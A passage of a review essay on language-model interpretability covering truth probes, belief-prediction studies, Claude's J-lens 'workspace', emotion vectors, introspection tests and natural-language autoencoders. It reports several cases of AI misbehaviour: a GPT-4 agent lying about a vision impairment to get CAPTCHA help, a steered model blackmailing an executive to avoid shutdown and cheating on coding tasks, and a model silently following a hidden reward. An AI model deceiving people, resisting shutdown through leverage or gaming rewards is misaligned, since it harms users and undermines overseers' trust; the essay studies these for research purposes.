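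*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that models have both general and specialised truth directions. The general ones are better for detecting truth across subjects, but the specialised ones are better for changing what a model does. This may be because a general direction is a mixture that works as a probe, while the model uses only the specialised parts. If so, the most uniform direction isn't the one that best meets the standard of use, and no single direction fully qualifies as the model's beliefs.

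### Predicting many choices from one number

A test of use should cover more than the answer to "true or false?", and researchers can run one without looking inside the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many questions about the same case. This is close to Dennett's idea that a belief is real if attributing it lets us describe and predict behaviour compactly.

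They used 500 cases of each of three kinds:

- **Patients.** The model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a transcript, and the unknown is whether a certain player is one.
- **Experiments.** The model reads about a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two conditions gave the higher average result.

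Each model gave 16 separate responses to every case. Three were estimates of how likely the unknown was: a number, a choice between five ranges, and a choice between five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions framed in three ways, each at four levels of risk. For example, the model might have to screen anyone whose chance of disease was at least 20%, treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or decide whether to take a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise.

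These three are equivalent for someone who cares only about the average result. If the chance of disease is p, the average gain from the bet is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 20%. The next table shows what a model should do if it assigns disease a 15% chance.

| Screen if the chance is at least | Points won if the patient is ill | Average gain from the bet | Screen or bet? |
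|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | −0.55 | no |
| 20% | 4 | −0.25 | no |
| 10% | 9 | +0.50 | yes |
| 5% | 19 | +2.00 | yes |

A single belief therefore implies 12 decisions. In practice, Smolin and Wilder allowed for some randomness and for models that misjudge the threshold. They assumed that

log-odds of saying yes = a + b × log-odds of the belief,

where a and b depend on the question and b is positive. The formula has to be simple, because with a complicated enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour at all. The same problem arises when researchers allow any map between a network and an algorithm.

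They tested nine models. They inferred a model's belief about a case from its three estimates and used that to predict its 13 decisions, and then they did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time (chance is 50%) and explained about 60–90% of the variation in the responses. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second number for each case made almost no difference, so one number captured nearly everything the responses had in common.

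A harder test fitted the formula on two kinds of case and two ways of posing the decision, then used it to predict decisions in the third kind of case, posed in the third way. The formula still predicted well for the best models. Asking these models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all their other responses combined.

Weaker models often set a higher threshold for a bet than for an equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder think such a model may still have a degree of belief, but doesn't convert it consistently into numbers and choices. Their view seems reasonable where the model's choices all rise and fall together. The strongest models hardly showed this difference.

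Goldstein and Levinstein had left open whether models behave stably enough to have beliefs, and this study is good evidence that the best ones do, at least in these tasks. But Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that models have beliefs. The prompts required models to reason in writing before each answer, so a model could estimate the chance of disease afresh each time and then follow the stated rule. Its answers would be consistent even if no lasting internal state connected them. This wouldn't matter to someone like Dennett, but someone who identifies beliefs with internal states would also need evidence from inside the model.

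### Paris, New York and a doubtful encyclopedia

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues looked for such evidence in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026). They told models something false, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. They copied activations from the model's reasoning into another run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in the copied activation.

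Their score is roughly the share of activations in which they found the true answer minus the share in which they found the false one. A positive score means they found the true answer, such as Paris, more often than the false one. The table gives typical scores for two models over 300 questions.

| What the model reads before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
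| "New York is a city." | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| "The capital of France is New York." | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same claim, with an instruction to defer to the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Merely mentioning New York had much less effect than claiming it was the capital, and the claim had more effect when it came from a better source. The scores also predicted the final answers. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the answer a model hadn't chosen, its preference shifted toward that answer in 67–85% of cases, depending on the model and task. Adding noise or unrelated activations had no similar effect.

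This shows that the patterns respond to something like evidence and affect the model's decisions. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as whatever guides the model's response, even if the model doesn't take it to be true. By this definition, if a model has to defer to a user who says that New York is the capital of France, and does so, it believes the claim. In everyday terms, it may only be going along with the claim, like a lawyer who accepts for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. Researchers could test this by asking the same model to plan a real trip to the French capital. If it books a ticket to Paris, it didn't believe the claim in the everyday sense.

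### What the model takes to be true and what others believe

A model also has to represent what people believe. Suppose it reads that Anna's meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, but that Anna hasn't seen the email. To predict what happens next, the model needs to represent both that the meeting is on Thursday and that Anna thinks it is on Tuesday. If a probe picks out "Tuesday", it may have found the model's representation of Anna's belief. If the model has a corresponding belief, it is that Anna is mistaken.

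A probe meant to find what the model takes to be true can easily pick up what some person believes instead. Levinstein and Herrmann include "Sentence is believed by person X" in their list of properties that such a probe might track. Testing the probe on uncontroversial facts about cities can't rule this out, because a sensible person would agree with all the true statements and none of the false ones. Researchers need examples in which the facts of the story differ from what the character or the user says. If Anna and the user both say Tuesday but the story gives another day, a probe for what the model takes to be true should match the story.

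An account of belief based only on behaviour still has to distinguish the model's beliefs from those of a character it plays. A model playing a medieval astronomer might say that the sun goes round the earth, bet on it, and plan observations accordingly. A single number could predict all these responses, but we would normally attribute the belief to the character. Smolin and Wilder note that people disagree about whether to attribute beliefs to a model, to a persona it adopts, or to a single conversation. One way to separate the model from the character is to end the role-play and see what changes.

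Marks and Tegmark cite a 2022 finding that AI assistants gave more false answers when given a biography of a less educated user. An assistant that does this may have a false belief, or it may be giving the answer it expects the user to give or accept.

The difference is especially important for detecting lies. To deceive someone, a model has to represent both the truth and the false belief that the lie is meant to produce. A monitor that treated the false belief as the model's own would classify the lie as an honest error.

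### When a model represents something and does not act on it

Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real question, expecting models to imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS, applied to the same model's activations, was 83.8% accurate, slightly higher than without the wrong answers, so the activations still contained the right answers even when the model gave wrong ones.

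It is tempting to say that the model knew better, but there are at least three explanations:

- The model may have the information in a form that its later layers don't use, which may be why the probes in *Interpretability without actionability* detected hazards that the model missed. Calling such information a belief would be misleading.
- The model may use the information but have another aim, such as continuing a pattern of wrong answers. People also act against what they would otherwise say is true when they bluff or play a part.
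- The probe may have worked out the answer from information that the model never combined.

An example that Marks and Tegmark repeat fits the second explanation well. In 2023, OpenAI described an agent based on GPT-4 that tried to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep out bots. The agent wrote in its private reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then told the person that it had a vision impairment. This was false, but the information that it was a robot still shaped its behaviour, because without that information it would have had nothing to hide.

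A belief doesn't have to affect every action, because what someone does also depends on what they want, but it should affect some. Researchers could test this in UnifiedQA by removing the misleading examples, altering the pattern for the right answer, and checking whether the model's output changes. If the pattern affected nothing in any setting, it would fail the standard of use, however accurately a probe could read it.

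### Which parts of the everyday concept fit

There is good evidence that models have several features of belief. They distinguish true from false statements about simple facts, and in the middle layers they do so even when the statements contain "not". Their representations change with how reliable a source appears to be. In the best models, probability estimates also agree with a wide range of related decisions. These features are a large part of what we rely on when we use people's beliefs to predict what they will do.

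The evidence that a single kind of state marks claims as true on every subject is weaker. The truth direction varies with the task, the layer and the wording of the prompt. None of these studies cleanly separates believing a claim from accepting it for some purpose, which a model that follows instructions will often do.

Beliefs also normally belong to one person and last for some time. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. For uncertain questions like these, it is often more accurate to say what a model believes in a particular conversation than what it believes in general. This probably matters less for well-known facts, which a model learns in training and so has in every conversation.

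The best evidence about behaviour and the best evidence about activations still come from different experiments. Researchers could combine them by looking in a model's activations for the number that predicts its decisions about a patient. The number might be encoded along a direction, or as a position on a curved surface like the one that represents the mean and spread of a list of numbers in Llama-3.2. Researchers could then raise the number and check whether the model's stated probability, bets and screening decisions all shifted by the right amounts. If they did, and researchers could change the pattern for a character's opinion separately, there would be little reason to avoid calling the pattern that encodes the number a "belief".

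## How well the terms workspace, emotion and introspection fit

Researchers have applied the neuroscience term "global workspace" to Claude, along with two older terms from psychology, "emotion" and "introspection". Global workspace theory specifies what a workspace does and what parts it has. Each of the three terms covers several features that occur together in people but may not in a model, so it makes sense to check each feature separately.

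### Global workspace theory

Your brain does many things you can't report, such as keeping you upright and working out the grammar of this sentence. But you can describe a small part of what it processes, hold it in mind and use it to decide what to do next. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain this difference.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. The brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The workspace has a small capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

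Entry to the workspace is also all-or-nothing. When a word flashes on a screen so briefly that people see it only half the time, brain activity either spreads widely and sustains itself or dies away about a quarter of a second later. Dehaene and Naccache call this sudden transition "ignition".

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, which is functional, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. The experiments on Claude concern access consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that phenomenal consciousness needs a separate explanation.

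### How the J-lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* begins its search for a workspace in Claude with verbal report. For each token in the vocabulary, it looks for the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token, either now or later in the text.

They used the Jacobian, a table of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of one vector on each entry of another. Here, the first vector is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the second is the final layer's stream at the same position or a later one, t′. They averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 texts:

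J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The average is meant to distinguish a general tendency to say a word from an effect that depends on a particular text. If a small change raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every text, the average effect is 2, but if it does so in only one text out of 1,000, the average is 0.002.

To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual final steps:

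readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is the model's rescaling of the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Without J_ℓ, the formula would be the logit lens. When *J-Space* applied the J-lens to the small Google model on the prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, several layers earlier than with the logit lens, and ranked first in layers 22–24.

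Each token has a J-lens vector, which is a row of W_U J_ℓ. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. Despite its name, it isn't a separate place in the model. Like the lens, it is limited to words that are single tokens.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses a concept in the readout, the Anthropic researchers exchanged the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation and left everything else in it unchanged. If V holds the two vectors side by side, the swap is:

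- c = V⁺h
- h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to h. σ swaps these amounts.

For example, suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 2). The activation contains 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", because 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.3, 0.4, 0). Exchanging the amounts changes the activation to (2.3, 2.4, 2). The third number stays the same because both vectors have a 0 there. Because the two vectors overlap, a dot product with "ant" would give 2.3 instead of 0.5, so the researchers need the pseudoinverse to separate them.

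In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this swap changed the answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked for 70% of 50 two-step prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap worked because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same layers.

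### A small part with a large effect

The researchers also tested whether the J-space has a special role, since patterns outside it might represent the same concepts and affect answers just as much. They made a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped each part separately.

In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. A swap succeeded if it moved the new item into the model's top five answers. In the other, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap succeeded if the answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely one.

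| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vector's variance in the J-space | 6–7% | about 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the rest | 5% | 28% |
| Success when swapping the rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Variance here is a share of squared length, so a part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The 6.5% doesn't measure how much of the model's information the J-space contains. The researchers scaled the two parts to the same size before swapping them, so the middle rows show that the J-space part has more effect than the rest of the vector at equal length, but not how much it contributes at its natural size. The last row is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the rest of the vector affects the answer mostly by changing the J-space.

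The result for naming follows partly from the method, since the researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says. Two-step questions are a better test because swapping "spider" for "ant" has to change a different word, the number the model gives as its answer.

### What the model does with the J-space

The J-space can contain the steps of a calculation the model isn't writing down. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Halfway through "crookedly", the readouts included "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. When Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42, and finally 49.

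The same representation can also serve several purposes. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 similar trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

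In the experiment with the Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" also changed the model's word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and its answer for the country's old currency from the peseta to the franc. But the model still wrote in Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so seeing a word in the J-lens doesn't show whether the model is using it for the current task. The number of characters in a line, by contrast, entered the J-space only when a question required it.

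The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. At the highest setting, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. It did worse than the unaltered Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets. It could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive, and find answers in a passage. It also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

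Anthropic's public summary describes this as a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", which is too strong. The model did about as well as before on MMLU, an academic multiple-choice exam that few people could pass without deliberate thought. It did much worse when it had to produce answers to trivia questions. In most of the tasks it could still do, it only had to choose an answer or find one in the prompt. The difference between choosing an answer and producing one may therefore explain part of the pattern that the researchers attribute to a difference between automatic and flexible thought.

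### Which parts of a workspace Claude has

| Part of the theory | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|
| Its contents are available for report | Strong, though the method selects for this |
| Many processes can use them | Good: one swap changes several kinds of answer, and MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions |
| Flexible tasks need it and routine ones don't | Good, but the routine tasks aren't always ones people find routine |
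| It has a small capacity | Mixed: about 25 vectors are active at once, but only about six unrelated words from a list |
| Contents enter by ignition | Suggestive |
| It connects separate specialised processors | Not shown |
| Feedback keeps its contents active | Absent while the model processes a single token |

Dehaene and Naccache consider the finding a "landmark in consciousness research" because it gives their theory a testable mechanistic version. They also find it interesting that the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it. They think Claude meets their condition of global availability and shows early signs of self-monitoring. But they say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", and they proposed an experiment on it while the Anthropic researchers were still working on the paper.

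The Anthropic researchers then ran a version of this experiment. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This resembles ignition, but it may be a general property of the middle layers of language models, where other work cited in the paper found similar sharp boundaries. Dehaene and Naccache also expect contents to compete for entry to the workspace. The evidence for this is weaker, since holding a concept in mind made Claude only moderately worse at arithmetic.

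Feedback is a larger difference between the model and the brain. izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, argues that the model has no workspace, because each layer passes information only to later ones and the J-space can't broadcast back to earlier layers. Dehaene and Naccache reply that successive layers may do the work that repeated loops do in the brain. Each word the model writes also becomes part of its input, which gives it a slower kind of loop.

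This reply explains how a transformer could do similar work without loops, but the broadcast still isn't global in the original sense. If layer 40 computes something, layer 10 can't use it until the model has written a word that depends on it. "Global workspace" suggests a hub that reaches every part of the system, but Claude's reaches only the later layers.

The comparison with the brain has still been useful, because it led to a finding that few people would have thought to look for without workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test in which people have to suppress an obvious response. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France, mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. When they removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France, but it failed to avoid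 the name about five times as often.

### Cognitive space or working memory

Anthropic also invited comments from AI researchers, which it published with Dehaene and Naccache's in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, most of whom work at Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

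1. Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
3. The stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, with specialised processors and global broadcast.

They find the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for the second suggestive. The model might, for instance, use unrelated mechanisms to make some representations available for arithmetic and others for creative writing. The J-lens would still group these representations together, because it selects whatever affects later words. They don't object to the name "global workspace", but they point out that nobody has found the specialised processors. They regard the results as the most significant evidence of consciousness found inside language models, but they remain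 very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, prefers the terms "cognitive space" or "working memory" to "workspace". A model that answers a two-step question in one pass has to keep the result of the first step somewhere. If many parts of the model can produce or use a concept, it is efficient for them to share one representation of it. Nanda finds the evidence for such a space overwhelming but takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

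Nanda and two colleagues also replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with some important differences:

- Swaps changed the items the model named, but the effect was weak.
- The experiments on several languages worked, while those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be due to errors in the replication or to the weaker model.
- For two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The questions may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model represents in closely related ways.
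- The layers divided less neatly into stages than Claude's did.

The last two results matter most for the theory, because they concern whether the model reasons through intermediate concepts and whether the workspace occupies a distinct range of layers. For now, the detailed picture applies to Claude, and other models may differ. Other researchers can check whether they do with fairly little data and computing power. Nanda's team needed only 25 short texts to compute the lens, and *JLence*, a public reimplementation, runs it on a single Apple computer with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

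"Working memory" fits the evidence better than "global workspace" because it implies less, but it isn't exact either. People forget a phone number within seconds unless they keep it in mind, whereas a transformer can use attention to retrieve what it computed many pages earlier. Its J-space therefore doesn't need to preserve anything for long.

### Emotion

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "emotion vectors". They asked the model to write short stories about characters who felt particular emotions, recorded its activations as it processed the stories, and averaged the activations for each emotion. They then subtracted what the averages had in common, which left a direction for each emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate".

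They then steered the model in a test where it manages a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Steering it towards "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail the executive, and steering it towards "calm" made it less likely. Steering it towards "desperate" also made it cheat more on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence the model's behaviour in some of the ways emotions influence ours. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything, or specify whose emotion a pattern represents. The same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or Claude. If the pattern for fear is active while Claude reads a message from a frightened user, it may represent only the user's fear, just as a pattern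 for "Tuesday" may represent Anna's mistaken belief about her meeting.

Some evidence suggests that the assistant has reactions of its own. In one J-lens experiment, a user mentioned taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said that the pain was gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, which is dangerous, the readouts included "unsafe" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the user's message. The model showed no such reaction before it was trained to be an assistant.

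In another experiment, the researchers told the model not to think about something, and it usually failed. The word "damn" then appeared in the J-space in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before assistant training. This result doesn't establish frustration, because the researchers haven't shown that the failure caused the word to appear. The instruction alone might have caused it.

The parts of the everyday concept fit to very different degrees:

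- Emotions involve a judgement about a situation, such as that it is dangerous. Claude makes judgements of this kind.
- Emotions change what people do. The steering results show that the vectors can do this too, though strong steering is weak evidence of what they do at normal strengths.
- Emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. Gross found the evidence for this mixed at best.
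- Emotions and moods can last for hours. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write.
- Emotions involve the body and feel good or bad. Claude has no body, and nobody has shown that it feels anything.

Butlin and colleagues point out that thinking something is bad doesn't itself feel bad. Contents of the J-space such as "dangerous" seem more like thoughts than feelings, so "emotion concept" is a safer name for the vectors than "emotion". The name still allows for the important finding that these concepts can change how the model acts.

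### Introspection and injected concepts

If a model says that it is thinking about the sea, it may only be imitating how people talk about their thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced a test called concept injection, in which the researcher knows what the right answer is:

1. The researcher finds the pattern for a concept, such as "lightning".
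2. They add it to the model's activations during a conversation that doesn't mention the concept.
3. They ask whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. They compare the answers with those from trials without an injection.

Some models detected the injected concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Some models could also distinguish their own earlier output from words the researcher had inserted, apparently by using a record of their intended output. Lindsey calls these abilities "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

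The later J-lens study found that a reported concept passes through the J-space. When the researchers injected J-lens vectors while Claude was reading the user's question, it reported the right concept in most trials. When the injected concept was lightning, Claude didn't mention it anywhere else in its reply, which suggests that the injection hadn't just made it say the word at every opportunity. When the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads that carry J-space contents most faithfully from one token to another, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%.

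The model's report therefore depends on what is happening inside it, which is part of what we mean by introspection. But a person who introspects also recognises a thought as their own. Claude may answer a question about its thoughts with whichever concept is most active, without representing that it is thinking of that concept.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, turn this concern into two requirements for introspection. The model must not be able to pass the test with information from the text alone, and it must use a representation of its own representations. In one experiment they re-examined, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers with access only to the text did just as well. In another, models had to detect tampering with their activations but couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input, so they may have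 noticed only that something was unusual.

Researchers also disagree about how much the word "introspection" should require. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's account of how it wrote a poem is not introspection, but that a model introspects in a minimal sense when it correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that this definition requires too little. A model might notice that its text is chaotic and conclude that its temperature is high, but anyone who read the text could do the same. Their definition requires the model to learn about itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. In their temperature experiments,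 models that seemed to introspect by the looser definition failed this test. The stricter definition is closer to the everyday meaning, since we normally expect people to know their own thoughts in a way that others can't.

Knowing how likely you are to be right also requires some self-knowledge. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering factual questions. On questions like those used in training, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how consistently a model would give the same answer. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital 95 times out of 100 is consistent but almost always wrong. The training may therefore not help models detect the errors they make confidently.

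Claude's descriptions of its own experience, however vivid, are even weaker evidence of self-observation, because the J-space seems to support descriptions of experience in general. When researchers removed part of the J-space, Claude's accounts of its own experience became detached and mechanical, but so did its accounts of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years.

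*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of concept-injection research and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller, who also co-wrote the Eleos commentary, describes the results as "fairly messy". One complication is that a model may deny having mental states because of how it understands itself as an AI, whether or not it has detected anything. Explanations that don't involve introspection account for much of the models' apparent success. The companies that own the most promising models don't let outsiders inject concepts into them, so Shiller thinks it is up to their researchers to show that these models are different.

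This seems right, though there is still something for "introspection" to describe. In the best experiments, the injected concept doesn't appear in the text, so a correct report has to draw on the model's activations. Models can also change some of their internal contents when asked. But there is no good evidence that a model represents its own state as a state, or that it knows about itself better than an outsider could. A more demanding test would inject the concept "lightning" in some trials, describe a thunderstorm in the prompt in others, and ask the model where the idea came from. A model that could reliably tell the two cases apart would be doing something much closer to introspection.

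## How much of a model's content can be put into human words

People need new words for a model's contents only if existing words leave a lot out. To estimate how much they leave out, we could describe an activation in ordinary language, give someone else only the description, and see how closely they can rebuild the activation. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported training language models to write such descriptions and to rebuild activations from them.

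### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study:

- **The verbaliser** receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- **The reconstructor** reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation. It keeps the model's layers only up to the one the original activation came from.

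Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − R(V(h))‖² between the activation h and R(V(h)), the reconstruction made from the description V(h). The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training reinforces the descriptions that lead to the closest reconstructions.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on summaries of short texts. To get these summaries, they asked another Claude model what a model reading each text would be "thinking about".

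They score the result by the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

After training on the summaries, the score was typically 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. At a score of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the mean activation were used as every reconstruction. Because the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, a typical reconstruction is still more than half as far from the original as the mean activation is.

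The 70% figure doesn't measure how much of what the model represents is captured in words, because variance measures the size of the differences between activations, and a small difference may greatly affect what the model does. Some of the missing 30% may also be noise. The score of 0.8 is not a limit, since each doubling of the training time raised the score by roughly the same amount.

### What the descriptions get right

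The researchers tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, which the model could infer from the conversation. For all three Claude models they studied, the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification task.

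The descriptions have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This pointed to the training data, where the researchers then found examples that paired a user message translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

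In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one activation, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't just promote the words of the answer, so the description had probably captured something the model used. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

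### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a source that wasn't in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved.

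A verbaliser could write "a text about dogs" whenever the text is a recipe, and "a recipe" whenever it is about dogs. If the reconstructor learned this code, it could still rebuild the activations perfectly. Training rewards the two modules for matching each other, whether or not the description is true. A pair that starts from deliberately false summaries can do nearly as well as one that starts from accurate ones. In some early runs without summaries, the text became gibberish while the score kept rising.

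The score is also a poor guide to which descriptions are most useful. Opus 4.6 had lower reconstruction scores than the two smaller models throughout training, but its descriptions did best on four of the five tasks. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the modules don't rely much on exact wording. But these tests can't detect a code like the one with dogs and recipes, because a false statement remains false after any of these changes.

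A better test was to delete individual claims from the description. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on the right subject also helped. This may explain many of the confabulations, since the reconstructor can still use the dynasty if the description names the wrong king from the right dynasty.

Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check than claims about a text, which people can check by reading it. The researchers studied one such claim, that the model suspects it is in a test, by varying conditions that should affect this suspicion. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track suspicion, but not that they measure how strong it is.

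The verbaliser may also add plausible inferences of its own, because it is a capable language model with a lot of information about Korean history. And it may be unable to express some of an activation's content. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

### Asking a model to define a new word

A different approach is to teach the model a new word for a concept, then ask it what the word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's vector. They paired requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", where "~" stands for the new word, with answers that showed the concept.

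They then asked the model for synonyms, or put twelve open questions to it and had another model turn its replies into a longer definition. To test a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. The score measures how far the word or definition moves the model's answers from normal toward the training examples, as a share of the full gap between them.

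| Concept in the training answers | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

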